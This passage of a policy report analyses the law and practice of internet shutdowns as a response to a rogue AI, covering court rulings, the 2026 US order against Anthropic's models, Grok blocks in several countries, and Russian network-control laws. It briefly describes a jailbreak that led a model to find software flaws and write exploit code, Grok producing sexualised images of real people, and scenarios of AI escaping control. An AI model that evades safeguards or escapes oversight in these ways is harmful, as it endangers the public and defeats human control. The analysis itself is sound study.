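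The clearest international ruling concerns Togo, which cut the internet for three days during protests in September 2017. Amnesty International and others sued in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In June 2020 the court held that Togo had violated freedom of expression and ordered the government to pay compensation. Togo had argued that national security was at stake, but it lost on legality because it could not point to a law that authorised the shutdown. Legality is the easiest of the three conditions for a government to meet next time, since a new law on rogue AI could provide that authorisation.

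The ECOWAS court also declared Nigeria's ban on Twitter unlawful in July 2022. In June 2021 it had ordered the authorities not to prosecute people for using the service while the case continued.

India's Supreme Court ruled on the long shutdown in Jammu and Kashmir in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (January 2020). It held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, that officials may not suspend access indefinitely, and that every order must be necessary and proportionate. It also required officials to publish their orders and review them regularly. The court did not itself restore access, and it left the reviews to a body that critics consider too close to the government, as OHCHR notes. The judgment rests on India's constitution, so it does not bind other countries, but it applies much the same test as the covenant.

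In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a smaller kind of overreach, in which the authorities blocked an illegal website and made a lawful one unreachable as a side effect. The court held that a blocking order must strictly target the illegal content, and that indiscriminate blocking arbitrarily interferes with the rights of the other sites' owners. The same reasoning would count heavily against disconnecting a city to stop one AI.

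National courts elsewhere have given mixed answers. Judges in Sudan and Zimbabwe ordered services restored during shutdowns, and in 2022 a Zambian court approved a settlement that restrained the telecoms regulator from imposing future shutdowns. In Pakistan, the Islamabad High Court ruled a shutdown illegal in 2018, but the Supreme Court overturned the decision two years later. According to OHCHR, an Indonesian ruling against the government was also overturned.

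Courts usually rule late. The Togo judgment came nearly three years after a three-day shutdown. Some judges dismiss a case once service returns, and many defer to the government on national security. They would probably defer even more if the evidence were secret computer logs about an AI.

### What a government could do about a rogue AI today

International law already leaves room for most of the measures likely to stop a rogue AI. The table shows how the rules would probably apply if the threat were real and serious.

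| Measure | Telecommunications law | Human rights law |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw an AI model | Articles 34 and 35 are barely relevant | Fairly easy to justify, especially if users have alternatives |
| Shut down a data centre | Little obstacle, unless it carries other countries' traffic | Justifiable if officials protect hospitals and other tenants |
| Cut off the networks an AI has entered | Article 34 allows it | Probably justifiable if narrow and short |
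| Cut the country's external links | Article 35 allows it, with notice | Very hard to justify |
| Turn off mobile data nationwide | Articles 34 and 35 offer some support | Unlawful in OHCHR's view; at best arguable in an extreme emergency |

Even when international law allows a measure, a minister needs a national law to order it. Few countries have a law for stopping AI systems, and an older law on cutting networks may be too vague to satisfy the covenant if it mentions only national security. A parliament could solve both problems by passing a precise statute, without waiting for a treaty.

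Speed is a more serious difficulty. OHCHR recommends that a court or another independent body authorise any shutdown beforehand, and that the government announce the legal basis, scope and duration in advance. These safeguards make sense for an election, whose date is known, but they could be too slow against an AI that was spreading by the hour, and an announcement might warn the AI. OHCHR makes no exception for urgent cases. A judge on call could probably authorise a shutdown in time, and a government could publish its order as the cut began. OHCHR's recommendations are not binding, so a short delay in publication would not necessarily break the covenant.

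The hardest case is the kind of catastrophe Gruetzemacher and Vermeer describe. A government facing one could proclaim an emergency under Article 4, notify the UN and the ITU, and defend a brief, partial network cut as a way to protect life. It would need evidence that the cut was slowing the AI, and it would have to restore service as soon as the cut stopped helping. It could not lawfully disconnect the public if isolating a few data centres would be enough.

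## Has AI already served as a reason for cutting off access?

Governments have cut off access to AI services several times, but no government is known to have shut down the internet and blamed a rogue AI. The most far-reaching action was an American order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Turkey, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have each acted against the chatbot Grok. These measures all removed an AI service or some of its posts, and none shut down a data centre or took anyone's phone offline.

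### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defence against attacks.

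Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

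The order removed an AI service, not internet access. Anthropic's customers could still use its other models, and websites and messaging apps worked as before.

Officials gave two reasons. In his letter, Lutnick said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters that Amazon researchers had found. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said publicly that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

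The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign spy agency could use a jailbreak, but neither fits the order very well. American criminals could use the same jailbreak, and the order would have left them with access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. But he applied it to foreigners everywhere. The risk that spies will hide behind a company in a friendly country is an argument for a broad rule, but it hardly explains a ban on Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

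Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), however, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern some factual basis, though it called the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented.

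Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe AI models. It wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process, and warned that the standard Lutnick had applied would stop almost every new release in the industry.

The government never published a finding that outsiders could check. The letter became public only because Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would have to change before he restored access. One of them, Ted Lieu, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act a month later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that officials had evaluated the risks themselves. He also said that other departments had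 not reviewed the order because it did not need their review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

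### Was it legal, and was it a pretext?

The best-known legal criticism is *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota. Rozenshtein thought the government had plausible legal authority but that the facts were murky. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it was unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting.

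The model's weights are the clearest candidate, because export law covers technology as well as physical goods. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would have affected only the company's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but banning all foreign access makes sense only if Anthropic's filters were failing to block them, which was in dispute.

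Officials could also argue that using the model from abroad counts as an export. Rozenshtein doubted this, because export controls have not traditionally covered software that people use online. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the department's own rules treat cloud computing as a service outside the controls. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026), but the government lifted the controls a week later.

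Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wants to switch AI models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Commerce officials had no law written for their problem, so they stretched an old one. A minister could stretch a telecommunications law in the same way to respond to a rogue AI, real or invented.

There is some reason to suspect that the June order was a pretext. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the blacklisting and criticised the government's "empty invocation of national security", according to Axios' *Judge blocks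 Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling did not cover the June order, but it makes the administration's claims about Anthropic harder to accept without evidence.

On the other hand, the government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic addressed the jailbreak, as one would expect if the jailbreak was the real concern. OpenAI also came under pressure and, as Perez notes, delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, although it did so under voluntary agreements. Officials were probably both worried about the models and more willing to act harshly against a company they disliked.

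### The blocks on Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions and posts publicly on the social network X. At least four countries have issued orders against it. The table shows those from Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia. The Philippines also blocked Grok over sexualised deepfakes in mid-January 2026 and restored access days later.

| Order | What it covered | Grounds or law that officials cited | How long it lasted |
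|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 9 July 2025 | About 50 of Grok's posts | Insults to the president, the republic's founder and religious values | No end date reported |
| Turkey, September 2025 | Grok's account on X | Law 5651, Article 8/A, on national security and public order | Not yet enforced when first reported |
| Indonesia, 10 January 2026 | Grok | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9, on prohibited content | About three weeks |
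| Malaysia, 11 January 2026 | Grok | Communications and Multimedia Act, Section 233, on illegal content | 12 days |

In July 2025, an Ankara court blocked particular Grok posts, but people in Turkey could still use the chatbot, as Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) explains. Some headlines wrongly suggested that Turkey had banned Grok. The court acted after the authorities complained of insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security* reports that the court also cited national security.

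The second Turkish order was broader and covered Grok's whole X account. A group that monitors Turkish censorship revealed it on 11 September, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*. Nobody knew which court had issued the order, and X had not yet carried it out.

Grok did post offensive content, and xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts. But it is hard to see how a chatbot's rude remark about a president threatens national security. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that Turkish courts commonly use Article 8/A for access bans. In May 2025, X blocked the account of the jailed opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu in Turkey after a court order. The courts apparently treated Grok much like a human critic, and they could block its posts without arguing that AI is dangerous.

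Indonesia and Malaysia had a much better case for cutting off access. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users were getting Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them probably sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Both estimates show that the harm was real and very large, but they are worldwide and do not show how many victims lived in Indonesia or Malaysia.

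Before restricting access to Grok, Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding safeguards. X replied mainly by pointing to its system for users to report abuse. The regulator judged this inadequate and called the restriction "preventive and proportionate", according to The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026). Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported that the regulator restored access on 23 January after X confirmed that it had added the safeguards.

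Indonesia suspended Grok three days after announcing an investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). It let Grok return on conditions around 1 February. Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported that X had promised in writing to make improvements, and The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported that officials would keep checking them.

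Both blocks also stopped people from using Grok for harmless things, and an order against the image tool alone would have been narrower. But X controlled that tool and had not fixed it when the blocks began. The restrictions covered the service that caused the harm and ended after the company promised changes, so they pass most of the tests for telling a real reason from a pretext.

In July 2022 the ministry used the Indonesian regulation to block eight sites, including PayPal, Yahoo and Steam, because they had not registered with the government, according to a court brief by the International Commission of Jurists (2023). Officials can therefore use it against a company that has merely failed to register, as well as one whose product undresses children in images.

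### Deepfakes as a reason to block whole platforms

Indonesia and Malaysia restricted Grok and left the rest of X available. If they had blocked X itself to stop the images from spreading, Access Now would have counted the block as an internet shutdown. Blocking only a chatbot fits its definition less well.

It is harder to find a clear case of a government blocking a whole social network because of deepfakes or AI-made disinformation. Officials may have little need to cite AI when they can already block a platform over misinformation in general, as Papua New Guinea's police minister did when blocking Facebook over "misinformation and pornography". But deepfakes do offer one new excuse, because an official could claim that a genuine video of police violence was fake and block the platform where people were sharing it.

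### Going offline to fix a flaw

By contrast, an organisation whose website is exposed to the October 2026 security flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, can take the site offline until engineers install a fix. AI may make such temporary closures more common. In CNA's *What would happen if the internet went down?* (2026), an academic warns that AI tools in the wrong hands can threaten systems the internet relies on faster than many organisations can patch them.

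A site owner who does this is hurt by the outage and so has a strong reason to end it quickly. The public loses access to one site but stays online. The stated reason is also fairly easy to check, because engineers can find out which versions of the software have the flaw and when a fix became available. A government could cite the same flaw to turn off mobile data, but disconnecting a million phones is a poor way to protect a web server. Officials who feared an attack through PHP would start with the vulnerable servers.

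### No known shutdown blamed on a rogue AI

An initial search up to early December 2026 found no case of a government citing a rogue AI to justify a network shutdown. The nearest precedent is Iran's 2025 shutdown, which officials partly blamed on cyberattacks.

A search like this can easily miss a case. A provincial governor might cite AI only on local television, in a language that few researchers understand. Many governments give no reason, and some orders are secret. The American order against Anthropic might have stayed private for longer if the company had not announced it. Access Now has also not yet published its full record for 2026.

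Still, a government that wanted to use a rogue AI to defend a shutdown to its voters, its courts or other states would have to mention the AI to them. The lack of any known example is therefore fairly good evidence that no government has made this a prominent public defence. It is much weaker evidence that no official has ever cited a rogue AI in a private order to a telecom company.

The idea is also new. Only about 20 weeks passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the July breach and early December. At the 2025 rate, about 100 new shutdowns would have begun in that time. Even if a researcher had read the actual official reason for all 100 and found no mention of rogue AI, they could only conclude, by the usual statistical rule, that fewer than about 3 per cent of shutdowns cite it, which would still allow seven or eight cases a year at the 2025 rate.

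Officials have also had little legal reason to cite rogue AI so far, because they can usually rely on older laws that don't require it.

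## Which states most want the power to disconnect?

Russia has done the most in recent years to gain the power to disconnect people. Since 2019 it has passed broad laws allowing this and built the equipment to carry them out. China and Iran already have similar control over their networks, while India and Myanmar have more recorded shutdowns but rely on simpler methods. None of the five is known to have asked for an international power to cut networks in a rogue-AI emergency.

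A government can show that it wants the power to disconnect by cutting access often, passing laws that allow it, building equipment for central control, or asking for the power in international talks. Any of these signs can mislead. Shutdown counts depend on wars, record-keeping and filters as well as on intent, and many governments inherited emergency laws that they never use. Equipment is better evidence of intent because it is expensive to build and maintain, though some of it also protects networks from attack. Diplomatic statements take the least effort, but they matter most for judging which governments would push for a treaty.

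### Two Russian laws for cutting people off

Russia passed its "sovereign internet" law in 2019, officially to keep its networks running if foreigners tried to disconnect them. The law lets Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, take central control of the public network when there is a threat to it. The current rules are in Government Decree 1667, which took effect on 1 March 2026 and runs for six years.

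The decree lists some ordinary technical threats, such as an overload that stops people calling an ambulance. It also lists access to information that Russian law restricts, and anything that makes those restrictions harder to enforce. A working VPN or an unblocked news site can therefore count as a threat to the network's security.

The decree's list does not mention AI, but it covers computer attacks on communications networks, whether or not anyone intended them. That would include an attack by a swarm of AI agents that disrupted a Russian network without anyone having told them to. The list also covers unregistered hosting companies that supply computing power, where an escaped AI might run. Russian officials could probably respond to a rogue AI under this decree without a new law.

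The procedure has few checks. The digital ministry, the Federal Security Service (FSB) or Roskomnadzor identifies a threat, and Roskomnadzor adds it to a list. That entry is itself the legal basis for central control, so Roskomnadzor can identify a threat and then act on it without a court's approval. It can consult an expert commission if its action could stop the internet working, but it does not have to, and it chooses the members with the agreement of the ministry and the FSB.

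Roskomnadzor can then order telecom operators, internet exchange points and the owners of cross-border cables to reroute traffic or reconfigure their equipment. It can give these orders by telephone. Rerouting and reconfiguration can cut people off as effectively as a shutdown, though none of the measures in the decree is called one.

Sergei Boyarsky, who heads the Russian parliament's committee on information policy, said the decree merely updated the 2019 rules. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that IT experts and digital rights advocates also thought it described what Roskomnadzor was already doing. Boyarsky denied any plan to isolate the Russian internet, but another member of parliament, Alexei Chepa, had just suggested isolating it if foreigners interfered in the 2026 election.

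In Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*, Alexander Simonenko of the cybersecurity company Xilant says complete disconnection is unlikely because the internet has no single switch. He is more worried about officials using an outside threat as an excuse to filter and reroute traffic within Russia. Operators can complain about wrongful blocking, and in extreme cases they can temporarily bypass the state's equipment if they tell the regulator, Roskomnadzor. Simonenko calls these safeguards "a bureaucratic veil". Russia has also rehearsed isolating its internet. Roskomnadzor said an overnight test in July 2023 succeeded, though four large operators would not confirm it.

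A second law, from February 2026, requires operators to cut mobile and fixed internet service when the FSB demands it. The first version of the bill tied this power to "emerging security threats", and officials defended it by pointing to Ukrainian drones. According to Meduza's *Russia’s parliament passes law allowing FSB to order communications blocked* (2026), lawmakers then removed the reference to threats and let the president decide, without having to show grounds, when the FSB may use the power, either nationwide or in one region.

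The Moscow Times (2026) reported that an official had said some of the wording was deliberately vague to "confuse enemies". Thirteen members of the lower house voted against the bill. The independent journalist Farida Rustamova says the FSB's shutdown orders are based on a secret decree Putin signed the previous August. He signed the new law on 20 February, and it protects operators from liability for the cuts, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Putin signs law enabling FSB to order individual internet and mobile disconnections*.

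The change to the bill is strong evidence that the government wanted a power that did not depend on any threat. It used drones to argue for the law but chose not to make drones, or any other threat, a condition for using it. The FSB therefore no longer needs a pretext under Russian law, and would need one only to persuade the public or other governments.

### Russia's filters and the plan for foreign traffic

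The 2019 law also required operators to install state filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials, TSPU ("technical means of countering threats"). These devices inspect data packets passing through an operator's network and can allow, slow or block them. Because Roskomnadzor manages the devices centrally, it doesn't have to wait for each company to carry out a block.

China has about three large telecom operators, while Russia has 3,500, according to an expert interviewed by Russia.Post, so China did not need to build its system the way Russia did. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, describes the Russian system as spread across the country but run from the centre, unlike China's national choke point. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) compares three sets of shutdown and blocking data and finds a sharp rise in all kinds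 of disruption since 2022. It argues that the earlier move to central control made this rise possible.

To check that operators comply, a Roskomnadzor inspector tries to open a blocked site, usually YouTube, and checks whether the state's filter logged the request. If the site opens and the filter has no record of the attempt, the operator can end up in court. Mediazona (2026) found that one Moscow judge issued five rulings in such cases on a single day in February 2026.

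According to www1.ru (2026), a Russian technology site, the digital ministry wants the filters to handle up to 100 per cent of Russian operators' traffic by the end of 2026 and wants to increase their capacity two and a half times by 2030. The state also runs its own version of the domain name system. *Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* reports that at least 13 sites, including YouTube, WhatsApp and The Moscow Times, disappeared from it in February. Those sites seem not to exist to anyone who looks them up through the national system.

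Roskomnadzor has added machine learning to its filters, at a cost of 2.27 billion roubles. The software flags connections that look like VPNs by examining the size and timing of data packets, the length of a session and the type of server at the other end. It does not read encrypted messages. In TechRadar's *Russia turns to AI filters to hunt down VPNs in 2.2-billion-ruble crackdown*, Dmitry Kuteynikov of the digital rights organisation RKS Global says the software has 101 users and seems to help staff decide what to block, so it isn't yet blocking connections on its own.

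Telecom sources say that traffic analysis of this kind gets 5 to 6 per cent of cases wrong. Companies' legal VPNs look much like the ones people use to get round censorship, so mistakes can disrupt businesses. Similar software might one day be able to block only a rogue AI's traffic, but the error rate suggests that it would also cut off some people who had nothing to do with it.

The Russian magazine Expert reports that the government set aside another 10.2 billion roubles in 2026 to install and upgrade filters. UA.News' *Russia is preparing to impose restrictions on international internet traffic* reports that the draft federal budget has nearly 60 billion roubles for 2027 to 2029. Forbes reported in March 2026 that overloaded filters were letting some blocked sites through, but Roskomnadzor denied this.

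In October 2026 Forbes also reported that the digital ministry was considering sending all foreign traffic through the filters and limiting how much of it each person could use. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* says the main target is VPNs. Most VPN servers are abroad, so everything a VPN user does counts as foreign traffic, even a visit to a Russian site. Under a plan from the spring, mobile operators would have charged customers extra above 15 gigabytes a month. The new plan would also cover home connections, and the state would enforce the limit itself.

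The ministry says it is too early to know which measures will reach parliament. The measures may also work poorly, because Russian web pages often load images or fonts from abroad, and traffic between two Russian computers can pass through another country. But if the government builds such a system, it could gradually reduce foreign access by lowering the limit. This would attract less attention than a blackout and be harder for monitoring groups to count.

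Outside observers generally think the Russian government's main aim is to protect itself. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) describes the March cuts in the capital as an early test of digital isolation, though it accepts that the reasons are unclear. Re:Russia, a research project on Russian politics, expects Russia to end up with an internet of allowlisted sites. OSW, a Polish think tank, says the security services want protection from political threats at home, but economic officials worry about the cost and propaganda officials fear losing their audience. The FSB seems to want the power to disconnect much more than other parts of the state.

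### What Russia's AI law controls

Russia's first comprehensive law on large AI models took effect on 1 September 2026, about six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the July breach. The law would have been an obvious place for a rogue-AI power, but Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, find that it does less to manage AI's risks than to support and control the companies that develop AI.

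The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some models that run on a home computer would meet this threshold. Developers can apply to have their models classed as "sovereign" or "national", which brings state support and possibly a protected market. To qualify, they must be Russian companies and must generate and store their models' answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The models must also pass an assessment of compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

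The digital ministry is still drafting the rules for the assessment with the FSB and another security agency, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. Laboratories would question each model and try to get round its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. These tests would show what a model will tell people, but very little about whether it might escape its operators' control.

Russia also has fairly little advanced AI of its own to contain. Several of its leading models are built on Chinese ones, and it cannot legally buy the best Western chips. If a highly capable AI caused trouble on Russian networks, it would probably be running abroad, where Russian officials couldn't switch off the data centre. They would have to act on the networks instead, and they already have the laws and equipment to do that.

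### China, Iran, India and Myanmar

China has few recorded shutdowns but probably controls its internet more tightly than any other state. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, the central government, approve temporary regional restrictions on network communications to protect national security and public order during a major incident. The authorities had already cut most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009.

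Chinese officials now have less need for such measures. The Great Firewall blocks foreign sites at the border, and the government makes domestic companies police their own users. China could isolate itself from a foreign AI more easily than almost any other large country could. Because it already has these controls, its shutdown count is a very poor measure of how much it values the power to disconnect.

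Iran has the tools for a shutdown, including a domestic network and allowlists, and a long record of using them. A state company controls the country's main international connections, so the government can cut them without the cooperation of hundreds of private operators. The Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior political, military and security officials, often gives the order, and it approved the nationwide shutdown during the November 2019 protests.

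India had 65 recorded shutdowns in 2025, most of them local. The Internet Society's tracker lists, for example, a cut of nearly seven days in Odisha's Malkangiri district and one of two days in a town near Jaipur, both during local unrest. India has no national filter like Russia's, so officials rely on orders to operators.

The legal basis for shutdowns in India is section 20 of the Telecommunications Act 2023, which replaced a colonial telegraph law of 1885. During a public emergency, or in the interest of public safety, the central government or a state government may suspend telecommunications if it considers this "necessary or expedient" for one of several purposes, including national security and public order. The act does not define a public emergency, so a government could easily describe a rogue AI as one.

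Under India's suspension rules of November 2024, the top civil servant in the central or a state home ministry must usually order the shutdown. Officials must publish the order, which must include reasons, cover a defined area and last no more than 15 days. A committee made up entirely of senior government officials reviews it within five days, without a judge or other outsider. Officials can issue a new order when the old one expires. India's law has much better safeguards than Russia's, but officials use it dozens of times a year, partly because so many of them have the authority to do so.

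Myanmar's military relies mostly on force to cut internet access. Section 77 of the Telecommunications Law of 2013 lets the ministry suspend a service in an emergency when this is in the public interest. The elected government used it in 2019 to cut mobile internet in parts of Rakhine and Chin states. Since taking power in a coup, the military has ordered shutdowns without publishing the orders, and a better statute probably would not have made much difference.

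The military is also getting better censorship equipment. In 2025, leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, indicated that it had supplied filtering technology to operators in Myanmar. A cybersecurity law passed that January punishes people who provide VPN services without permission. Myanmar may eventually rely less on blackouts and more on filters, as China does, in which case it would record fewer shutdowns even though the military had more control over the internet.

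### Section 706 and Britain's reserve powers

People would worry a good deal if Russia had passed a law like Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934. It gives the US president separate emergency powers over radio and wire communications.

The US president may close radio stations, or let the government take them over, if he considers this necessary for national security or defence. He must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality. His power over wire communications, which Congress added in January 1942, applies only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States. It ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

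Under these triggers, the president would struggle to justify closing fibre-optic lines if an AI escaped from an American company, because the escape would not obviously be a threat of war. But he could fairly easily call it a national emergency. If a mobile phone mast counts as a radio station, which is a plausible reading, he could then order masts to close. That would disconnect millions of phones but leave data centres online through their cables, which is nearly the opposite of what containment requires.

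Lawyers disagree about whether section 706 covers the internet. The act defines wire communication broadly, to include writing, signals, pictures and sounds sent by wire or cable, along with the facilities and services involved. In 2010 a Senate committee said the section already allowed a president to take over wire communications and shut a network down. But its members were promoting a cybersecurity bill that critics called an "internet kill switch", so they had a reason to make the existing power sound alarming.

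The counterargument is that Congress wrote the section for telephone and telegraph companies, whose physical stations could be closed. Judges might want a clearer statement from Congress before they let a president disconnect the country, and a broad order would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. No court has settled the question, and no president has used the section to cut the public's internet access. Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, nevertheless treats that as a serious possibility in *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*.

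The United States has no national filtering system that would let officials carry out such an order from one control room. Since 2006 the federal government has had a procedure for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone, but it has kept most of the details secret. Local officials have also cut service on their own. In August 2011 the San Francisco area's rail operator turned off phone service in some stations to disrupt a protest.

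Britain has two main powers. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can order the regulator Ofcom to suspend or restrict a telecom company's service to protect public safety, public health or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations when existing law is not enough. These must be proportionate, Parliament must approve them within a week, and they lapse after 30 days. Police had Wi-Fi turned off in London Underground stations during climate protests in April 2019, which shows that small shutdowns can happen even under tight emergency laws.

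### The evidence side by side

The first three columns after each country's name show conduct. The last shows what the government has asked for or supported in international talks.

| State | How often it cuts access | What its law allows | Central control equipment | What it asks for abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Very often, mostly on mobile networks | Shutdowns on the FSB's demand; central control for a broad list of threats | National filters, still expanding | State control of national networks; no binding AI standards yet |
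| China | Rarely | Regional restrictions with central approval | The most extensive | UN-led AI governance, human control of AI, respect for sovereignty |
| Iran | Often, sometimes for months | Orders from the top security council | State gateways, a domestic network and allowlists | A sovereign right to regulate telecommunications |
| India | Very often, mostly locally | Suspension for up to 15 days per order | No national filter | Broad AI cooperation |
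| Myanmar | Most often in Access Now's count | Suspension in an emergency | Newer filters; otherwise force | Little on this subject |
| United States | Rarely | Closing radio stations in an emergency and wire facilities in war; coverage of the internet disputed | No national filter | No central international control of AI, as of 2025 |
| Britain | Very rarely | Suspension by Ofcom; short-term emergency rules | Nothing comparable to Russia's | AI safety cooperation; opposition to shutdowns |

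Russia is the only one of the seven states that shuts down the internet frequently and has also recently and rapidly expanded both its legal powers and its national filters. Iran comes close, and its blackouts have been more complete.

### Do the heaviest users lead the demand for AI emergency powers?

The public evidence doesn't suggest that the governments that cut the internet most are also asking for international emergency powers over AI, even though a treaty could make their shutdowns look respectable.

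Russia seeks to lead on international AI norms while restricting foreign language models at home, according to Ryzhova and Nadibaidze's *Artificial Intelligence, Technological Sovereignty, and Internet Control*. But it has resisted binding rules. Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said it was too early for common AI standards even among the BRICS countries, which include Russia, China, India and Iran. When the UN Security Council first debated AI in July 2023, Russia's representative questioned whether the Council should be discussing it.

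Russia prefers to keep the decision to disconnect for itself. PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests* quotes Russia's foreign policy doctrine, which reserves the right to take "symmetrical and asymmetrical measures" against hostile acts that use information technology. A government with that position would gain little from an international body that could ask to see its evidence.

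Russia has for many years sought international recognition that each state may control its own part of the internet. At an ITU conference in Dubai in 2012, Russia, China and several Arab states supported a proposal along those lines, but withdrew it after strong opposition. Russia, China and Iran signed the conference's final treaty, while the United States, Britain and India did not sign it at the conference. This demand for legitimacy was explicit but general, and it came long before escaping AI agents were a concern.

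China comes closest to combining the two subjects. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control and that countries should respect each other's sovereignty. A government could cite both principles to defend cutting off a foreign AI. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) finds that China's UN statements in 2024 and 2025 are deliberately ambiguous and rely on broad principles. "Human control" could mean an off switch in a laboratory, a ban on autonomous weapons or a national firewall, so interpreting the phrase as a request for emergency powers over networks would be a stretch.

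The evidence from the other three countries supports the guess even less. India signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, alongside China, Britain and the United States, and hosted the AI summit of February 2026. The declaration warns about loss of control but gives no one the power to stop an AI. Iran's known arguments at the ITU concern its own networks and Starlink. Myanmar's generals have had little opportunity to ask for a power to stop AI, because the ambassador appointed by the government they overthrew kept the country's UN seat for years after the coup.

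Most specific proposals to switch off AI come from elsewhere. Members of the US Congress, Californian officials and British politicians have called for a form of kill switch for AI models or data centres, and American researchers have gone further. The UN's advisory body on AI made seven recommendations in 2024, which the Russian International Affairs Council lists. They include a scientific panel, a fund and a new UN office, but no power to stop an AI system.

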